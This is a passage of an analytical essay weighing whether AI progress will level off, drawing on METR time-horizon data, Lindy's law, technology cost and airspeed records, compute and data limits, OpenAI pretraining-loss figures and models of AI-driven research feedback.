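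On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. This is a little harsh on researchers who had said that they were not making a rigorous forecast. Their warning about fragile forecasts also holds up better than their curve, because it applies to exponentials too. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, METR's three doubling times give very different horizons for November 2026:

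- 196 days (the trend since 2019) gives about 9 hours.
- 131 days (since 2023) gives about 29 hours.
- 89 days (since 2024) gives about 140 hours.

The middle figure is close to the 27 hours METR reported, although the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed. Someone who assumed only that growth was exponential could have been wrong by a factor of three in one direction or five in the other.

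Forecasters who followed the series closely also had trouble. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a noisy measurement of Opus 4.6 had led Cotra to think this forecast was much too conservative, but the November figure was close to it.

Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, a company can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget, but not for long. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though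 the forecast also covers 2027.

### How the measure shapes the curve

The same test results can produce a plateau or an exponential, depending on the unit. If a test consists entirely of one-hour tasks, and a model's odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles, then a model that solves 50% of the tasks has a time horizon of 1 hour. At 90% its horizon is 9 hours, and at 99% it is 99 hours. A graph of the scores flattens as they approach 100%, while a graph of the horizons rises steeply.

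Something similar happens with METR's real data. *How to game the METR plot* used only each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, not which tasks the model solved, and recovered the same exponential trend. The time horizon is therefore largely an overall score converted into hours. The conversion removes the score's upper limit, but it also magnifies errors near the top of the scale, where a few tasks can change the horizon by many hours. That is why Opus 4.6's interval stretched from 5.3 to 66 hours. Any set of tasks also limits how long a horizon it can measure.

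Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, published the most thorough statistical criticism in October 2026, reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* instead estimates this relationship from the data. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the apparent progress after GPT-4 took little improvement in ability.

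Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each AI an ability score based on its results across all the tasks, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's plotted values. Ability therefore rose at a steady rate on a scale where equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. This produces exponential growth in hours because each step corresponds to multiplying the length of the task. That relationship may not hold for longer tasks. The horizon could leap without much change in ability if month-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than week-long ones, or stall while ability keeps improving if they are far harder.

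The choice of formula matters less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, then tried a different formula for how success declines with difficulty. Both formulas ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar size.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. Under the simple rule above, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success could handle tasks of about 7 hours at 80%, 85 minutes at 95% and 16 minutes at 99%. These shorter horizons matter a great deal to anyone who needs reliable work, but they don't by themselves suggest a plateau, because under that rule all four horizons double at the same pace.

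### Test results and work inside companies

Test scores can also keep rising while progress on ordinary work is much slower. METR has pointed out that AI companies can train on anything a computer can grade, so it is hard to build a computer-graded test that does not overstate real-world performance. METR's tasks also tend to be self-contained and well defined, while software engineers usually deal with unclear requests and a large body of existing code. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics.

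Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps mentioned earlier come from comparing each company's models with estimates for the same models at an 80% success rate. The post also reports 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, using an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September.

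Naam derives that estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and not from METR's own tests. Converting the score into a time horizon gives a result about as long as the horizon METR measured for public models in November at the easier 50% standard. The larger gaps are therefore due in large part to the conversion, and the figures of 33 and 41 are the better guide.

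The claim that the gap is widening has a similar weakness. By Naam's count, the gap roughly tripled between June and October. OpenAI's figure for real tasks was still growing during that time, so the estimated horizon must have more than tripled in about four months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of only 2.2. At least part of the widening therefore comes from using an estimated horizon that rises faster than METR's own trend.

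Even so, a gap of thirty or forty times is too large to dismiss. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, though Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under the simple rule above, that alone would cut its horizon to about a quarter, which would still leave a gap of around tenfold.

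None of these figures cover Anthropic, which has published no comparable data and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's internal data show a lower, slower-rising curve than METR's tests do, but they cover only a few months, so finding an inflection point in them would be even harder than in METR's series.

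### Other forecasts of flattening

Alexander's hall of fame also includes the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept showing the decline levelling off while the actual rates kept falling. The UN had some basis for this, because its statistical model draws on countries where birth rates fell earlier, and some of those did stabilise or recover. South Korea's rate fell from about 1.2 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024. The decline may finally have levelled off there, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, but only after the rate had fallen to a level that few people had thought likely.

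The other entry is solar power. Alexander attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Its main scenarios repeatedly had annual installations roughly levelling off, but installations grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 600 in 2024. The agency describes its scenarios as the consequences of particular government policies, not as predictions. That excuses some of the error, but not the fact that the scenarios were too low year after year. Growth was also less steady than Alexander suggests. Installations barely rose in 2018, after China cut its subsidies.

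Alexander chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Other predictions of a slowdown have come true. Many demographers had expected world population growth to slow, because birth rates had already fallen in countries that industrialised. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had instead fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

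The geologist M. King Hubbert made a more precise forecast. In 1956 he predicted that oil production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He used geologists' estimates that the country would eventually produce 150 to 200 billion barrels to work out when production would have to turn down, so he did not have to infer the ceiling from the early part of the curve. The demographers also knew something about the cause of the slowdown that they could not have learned from the population curve alone.

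But Hubbert's ceiling did not last. It was based on the drilling methods of the time, and American production passed its 1970 record in 2018, after companies learned to extract oil from shale. Nobody has an estimate of AI's ceiling that is even as good as Hubbert's.

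## How long do unexplained trends usually last?

Some forecasters who lack a good estimate of AI's ceiling use the trend's age to predict how long it will continue. They apply Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The law is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows and careers would run. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends it as the default for anyone who treats AI progress as a complete mystery.

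### Gott's argument

The best-known case for the rule comes from J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott had no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment in the Wall's life, so he saw a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of it. If a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters had passed, it had two years and eight months left. The Wall came down 20 years later. Gott then published the idea in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

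The general rule takes only a few steps. Suppose a trend is T years old and will last L years in total. If we observe it at a random point in its life, the share of its life that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is no more than T/(T + t). The chance that a random number between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value, so:

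P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since it last erupted. If the sign shows ten minutes, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it shows 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before his post. The formula gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years and a 59% chance that it ends within ten, so even this rule does not assure a long run.

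The median remaining life is T, because the formula gives one half when t equals T. The mean is infinite, because it is the sum of the chances of surviving each future year, and these shrink too slowly for the sum to settle. For a seven-year-old trend, the next 7 years add 4.9 years to the mean, the 14 after that add another 4.9, the 28 after that another 4.9, and so on without end. The median is the more useful figure because small chances of very long lives dominate the mean.

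The distinction affects Alexander's number. He says that a process continues "on average" about as long as it already has, but his calculation uses the median. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the mean and median versions of the law are incompatible. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, the chance of lasting t more years is the square of Gott's formula. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years.

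The choice of start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that founded AI as a field | 70 years | 3% | 13% |
| 2012, the breakthrough of deep neural networks | 14 years | 13% | 42% |
| 2019, Alexander's "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| 2024, when METR's time horizons sped up | 2 years | 50% | 83% |

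Alexander's wording arguably favours the last row. He says that a trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape, and METR's series began growing faster in 2024. But the next change could also be a speed-up, so the formula, which gives the chance of any change, overstates the chance that the trend flattens.

The start date also determines how fast the trend is. Public models had reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours by November 2026. Two more years at the average pace since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, would take that to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The recent pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, would take it to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The slower trend has a 78% chance of lasting those two years, and the faster one has a 50% chance. It would be a mistake to apply the 78% to the faster trend, because that figure depends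 on the slower trend's greater age.

### Is this a random moment?

Gott's derivation assumes that we come across the trend at a random time. He says he wouldn't use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin.

People may similarly be paying attention to AI because its progress has become dramatic. On a logistic curve, half of all growth comes after the inflection point. If the number of people who notice a trend is proportional to how fast it is growing, half of those who ask how long it will last are asking after it has begun to slow. But people could also have started watching AI near the beginning, as guests at a wedding see the start of a marriage, and then the formula underestimates how much longer its progress will last.

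Ord describes another method, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and gives nearly the same answer without requiring a random arrival. Suppose the trend has a fixed chance of breaking each year, but we don't know what it is and initially consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n unbroken years, the chance of a break in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For a seven-year-old trend that is 1 in 9, and the chance of a break within two years is 1 in 5, close to Alexander's 22%. The estimated risk falls as the trend ages because each unbroken year is evidence that the yearly risk was low all along, not because the trend becomes sturdier.

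This version is weaker if the yearly risk is rising, which it may be. Ord finds that older things still have longer expected futures if the risk grows as a power of time, such as its square. The effect disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it roughly does for people in old age. AI progress has relied on exponentially growing spending, and if the risk of a break grows with that spending, seven good years are much less reassuring.

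### When we know something about the limits

Caves, a physicist, criticizes the rule using cases where we know more than something's current age. At a stranger's 50th birthday party, Gott's formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. In another case, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and wakes to find that 20 have passed. He knows he has exactly ten minutes left, but the formula gives him only a two in three chance of having at least that long.

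These absurd results come from a hidden assumption about lifespans. Deriving Gott's formula from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, requires assuming beforehand that a total life of one to two years is as likely as one of two to four years, or of 1,000 to 2,000. Few people believe that about human beings, and it's odd to believe it about a trend in AI.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defends the rule with tests. His usual version gives a 95% chance that something will last between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* article appeared, the prediction had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. But the upper end of the range is 1,521 times the lower end, which makes a correct prediction easy to achieve. A high success rate across a population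 also doesn't make the rule right about a member we know something about. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to his colleagues, and Gott expected the formula to work for at least 22 of them. The two doubtful cases were puppies, and anyone who knows that a dog is a puppy can tell in advance that the prediction may fail.

Gott agrees that more information gives a better forecast. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the article came out, and he stayed for another 2,795. From the 127 days alone, the formula predicted that he would stay between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit of two terms narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796.

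Alexander would accept most of this. He offers Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says understanding the process is better. Forecasters are not truly ignorant about AI, since they know a good deal about chips, electricity and money, so the 22% is best treated as a starting point to adjust.

### How real technologies have behaved

Technology records offer a more direct test of whether trends persist. In *How predictable is technological progress*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each year in the data, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead without using later data. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

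In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of changes, is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term accounts for future shocks and the second for errors in estimating the trend. With five years of data, the typical error ten years ahead should be five times the error one year ahead. Actual errors grew roughly this way. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. More than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This would be expected if some of the curves were gradually flattening, though there is little data at that range.

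These results make extrapolating trends look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. METR's time horizons measure something quite different, but they have been growing about tenfold a year, which is well outside the range in which anyone has tested the method.

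Knowing part of a trend's cause may not make the trend much easier to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and when one kind of forecast was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

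Performance trends are less regular than cost trends. Sood and Tellis, two marketing professors, found that technologies improve in large jumps after long periods of no progress, rather than along a single smooth S-curve. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost 20 years and lost its lead to arc lamps, then improved enough to regain it. During the stagnation, plenty of data would have supported the mistaken conclusion that the technology had reached its limit.

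*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared forecasting methods by hiding the last five years of data for 25 technologies and predicting them from the rest. Exponential curves typically missed by a little under 60% and logistic curves by about 30%. Assuming that nothing would change did better than either, with a typical error of about 27%. The best method was a model in which technologies improve in irregular steps with waits between them. Its typical error was about 22%, which fell to about 14% when it also used information such as the number of competing technologies.

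The two sets of findings are compatible because costs can fall a little every year as factories improve, while the best performance on the market rises only when a company launches a better product. AI models also improve in steps, although the gaps between steps have been months rather than years. A year without improvement would therefore be weak evidence that AI had reached a limit.

### The airspeed record

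The airspeed record, which Alexander uses as an example of a trend that really did stop, combines several S-curves.

| Year | Record (km/h) | Aircraft | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 41 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston |
| 1920 | 313 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | piston |
| 1934 | 709 | Macchi M.C.72 | piston |
| 1939 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston |
| 1945 | 976 | Gloster Meteor | jet |
| 1955 | 1,323 | F-100C Super Sabre | jet |
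| 1965 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet |

By the late 1930s piston aircraft were close to their limit, and the speed record rose only 6% in five years. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to it in 1939 would have correctly predicted that propeller aircraft would level off, but missed that jets would soon push the record higher. Progress with jets then slowed around the speed of sound before engineers got well past it. The record kept climbing because a new technology arrived as the old one flattened, which the multiplied sigmoids of Ge and colleagues also require.

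Then no successor came. In the ten years to 1965, the record had multiplied by two and a half, with no sign of slowing. Gott's formula would have put the chance of the rise ending within five years at about 8% counting from 1906, or 20% counting from the first jet record in 1945. But the record rose only 6% in the next 11 years and has not moved in the 50 years since. One such failure doesn't refute the formula, since every long trend must end when its age suggested that it would continue.

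Flight faster than the official record was physically possible. The record covers only crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines that take off and land unassisted. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached about 10,900 km/h in 2004. Alexander attributes the halt partly to the limits of the last type of engine and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop a better one. An engineer and an economist working together might have foreseen both causes in 1965, but they could not have done so from the shape or age of the curve.

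## What could prolong AI's rise or end it?

The airspeed record stopped rising when one kind of engine reached its limits and nobody paid for a better one. AI could stall for the same two reasons. Companies need chips, electricity, money, training data and better algorithms, and progress slows if enough of these run short. But unlike a faster plane, a better AI can help with the research behind its successor, which could keep AI improving after other inputs have slowed.

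### Computing power, electricity and money

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and for years companies improved their models largely by performing more of them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth, because AI chips deliver roughly 30% more operations per dollar each year. The rest came mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

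The computing power used to train AI cannot keep growing fourfold every year indefinitely. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computing power as was used for GPT-4, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest limits. Chip factories and power lines both take years to build. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That growth of about 15% a year is far too slow to sustain the fourfold increases for long unless chips become much more efficient.

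AI revenue has grown faster than electricity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. In an October 2026 post, Todd put the two companies' combined revenue at about $100 billion a year by July. At eightfold growth, that would exceed the world economy's annual output, about $120 trillion, in roughly three and a half years. Revenue growth must therefore slow sharply before 2030, unless AI makes the economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

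A slowdown in spending might matter less than these figures suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. He discloses that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. If both numbers are right, the computing power used to train many leading models rose less than fivefold in three years. At the older rate, it would have risen about ninetyfold.

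The comparison is between two companies and leaves out the chips that run finished models and test new ideas. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. But anyone who predicts that an electricity shortage will cause a plateau now has to explain why the shortage would also stop algorithms from improving.

### Data

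A model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that companies would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Companies can train a model on the same text several times, but the model learns less with each repetition.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code partly avoids the limit on human-written text, because models learn from their own attempts, which can be graded automatically. Models can't get such training data without human graders for work that only people can judge. A shortage of human data would therefore most harm models' judgment, which is already worse than people's.

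### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same performance. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, collects estimates of how long this efficiency takes to double in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2019, and about every 8 months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a language model of fixed quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain some of that. Forethought settles on a doubling time of 6 months, a fourfold gain each year.

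More recent figures are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold a year, and there are rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies. Most of these numbers also leave out new abilities, such as writing working software, that go beyond doing the same tasks more efficiently.

Algorithms don't always improve this way. Forethought also cites a survey covering several decades of algorithms from across computer science. For very large problems, nearly half the types had hardly improved, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and the fastest quarter had doubled more than once a year. Language models have so far been in the fast group, but it is hard to predict when a field will leave it.

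### What OpenAI's loss data show

In November 2026, OpenAI released measurements that bear directly on whether one part of AI development has levelled off. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of this quantity:

−ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A better predictor has a lower loss, though the loss cannot reach zero because no text is perfectly predictable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. He refers to the loss by another name, log-perplexity.

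OpenAI tested its models on text from its own code, which the models had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

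Standard scaling laws predict that the loss will fall more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed percentage of the avoidable error and leaves less to remove next time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the decline sped up instead. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and between five and six months at the new one.

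Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off. That is a fair reading, but it does not mean the new pace will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gives a less exciting explanation for the pace. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. By this account, the gains from two years of ordinary human research, and from chips the company had not been able to use fully, then came all at once.

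The numbers fit this account well. METR's slow trend line falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, even though GPT-4 alone was 0.08 below GPT-3.5, so OpenAI's base models must have improved very little on average in the years after GPT-4. If the steep fall is mostly catching up, it should slow once the backlog is gone. Pachocki's post raises the possibility of an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The two views imply different losses for next year's models, so those results could show which is right.

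A lower loss also need not mean an equally large gain in ability. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, and it also leaves out a model's ability to reason through a problem at length. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could be much better at predicting the next token but only slightly better at using a long chain of reasoning.

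Pachocki published the data to propose that companies deliberately slow AI progress. They would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Such an agreement could make progress level off even if no input ran short.

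### How AI could speed up its own development

The feedback from automated AI research has four steps:

1. AI systems do research that people used to do.
2. The extra research finds better algorithms.
3. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips.
4. Those researchers do still more research, and the cycle repeats.

Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Models of the process represent this with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

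Suppose a company's chips never change and AI does all of its research. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months. To keep the arithmetic simple, the workforce grows only at the end of each stage.

| Doubling of cumulative effort | Time taken if r = 2 | Efficiency afterwards | Time taken if r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
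|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 4 times | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 2nd | 6 months | 16 times | 17 months | 2 times |
| 3rd | 3 months | 64 times | 24 months | 2.8 times |
| 4th | 1.5 months | 256 times | 34 months | 4 times |

The second doubling requires twice as much work as the first. If r is 2, there are four times as many researchers to do it, so it takes half as long, and all the stages together take less than 24 months, however many there are. If r is 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many researchers, so the second doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Efficiency then takes more than seven years to grow fourfold, and although it never stops growing, it grows by a smaller percentage each year. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

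Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 6 months while effort doubles every year, r is 2. Forethought uses the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort and finds that software efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1. In that case, fully automated research could produce far more advanced AI within months, without any new chips.

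This calculation counts only researchers, but research also requires computing power to test ideas. In a common economic model, research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Four times as many researchers on the same chips then produce only twice the effort, so r would have to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they do so as quickly as they multiply researchers, the threshold returns to 1. But some experiments only show their results at full scale, and those would still need a lot of computing power.

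Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a similar problem with the estimates of r. Some algorithms help large models far more than small ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. But the new algorithms might have given only a 2.5-fold gain at the old scale, and that smaller gain is the relevant one for an explosion on fixed chips.

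Davidson invented these numbers for illustration and considers the effect small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But even a small effect can matter when r is near the threshold. The correction in this example reduces r by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, so that progress would gradually fade instead of exploding.

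### The time each cycle takes

In the fast case above, the tenth doubling would last about 17 hours. No company can design, train and test a new generation of AI that quickly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of the feedback loop have neglected this. The models usually treat improvement as continuous, with each gain feeding back into research immediately. But the next gain comes only after the company has completed another cycle of design, training and testing. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

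If the generation time has a minimum, AI cannot reach infinite capability at a finite date, as some of the equations imply it will, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that a mathematical singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. Halving it every cycle would be fast enough. But if the cycles lasted 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would still grow without limit, so there would be no singularity however large each improvement was.

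Growth can still be extremely fast. If no cycle in the r = 2 example can be shorter than three months, efficiency reaches 16 times its starting level after 18 months, as before. It then reaches 64 times after 21 months, 576 times after 24 and about 28,000 times after 27, because each generation does far more research in its three months than the last one did. Ord's argument rules out the infinite spike but not this faster-than-exponential growth. A longer minimum cycle would give people more time between generations to notice problems and react.

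An intelligence explosion would also end in a plateau. Any task requires some minimum amount of computation, and software cannot become more efficient than that. As the remaining improvements become scarcer, r would eventually fall below 1, and progress on fixed chips would start to slow. Ord similarly argues that the equations may describe growth well for a while and then fail as it approaches an upper limit. The explosion would therefore be an unusually steep part of an S-curve, and whether it leads to superintelligence still depends on whether the upper limit is high enough.

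### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad doubts that rapid progress would last, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. One of his examples is the decline in drug research known as Eroom's law. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a regular pace between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry came to put 18 times as much research into each step. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

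He is right that returns diminish, but his chip example shows that they can diminish a great deal without falling below the threshold. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. If chips could have done their own research without needing new factories, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity, whereas drug discovery would have petered out under the same conditions. The dispute is therefore about whether AI research is more like chip research or drug discovery, and Forethought's evidence on software puts it closer to chips.

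Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be a long training run or a decision about which result to believe. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it would happen only once, and the remaining tenth would then limit progress.

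Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he estimates from the best data he could find in September 2026 that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate can be pictured as a version of Chalmers's shrinking gains, with each gain only one-fifth to one-tenth as large as the last. An initial 10% improvement would then lead to a total improvement of 11% to 12.5%, so AI would speed up its own progress somewhat without setting off runaway growth.

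Naam thinks the loop is weak because real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, companies have needed exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress, and they may need better AI just to keep it from slowing. He still expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He published his estimate before METR released the most detailed evidence on the subject in November.

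### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits.

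METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

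METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace doubled, then by that guess AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

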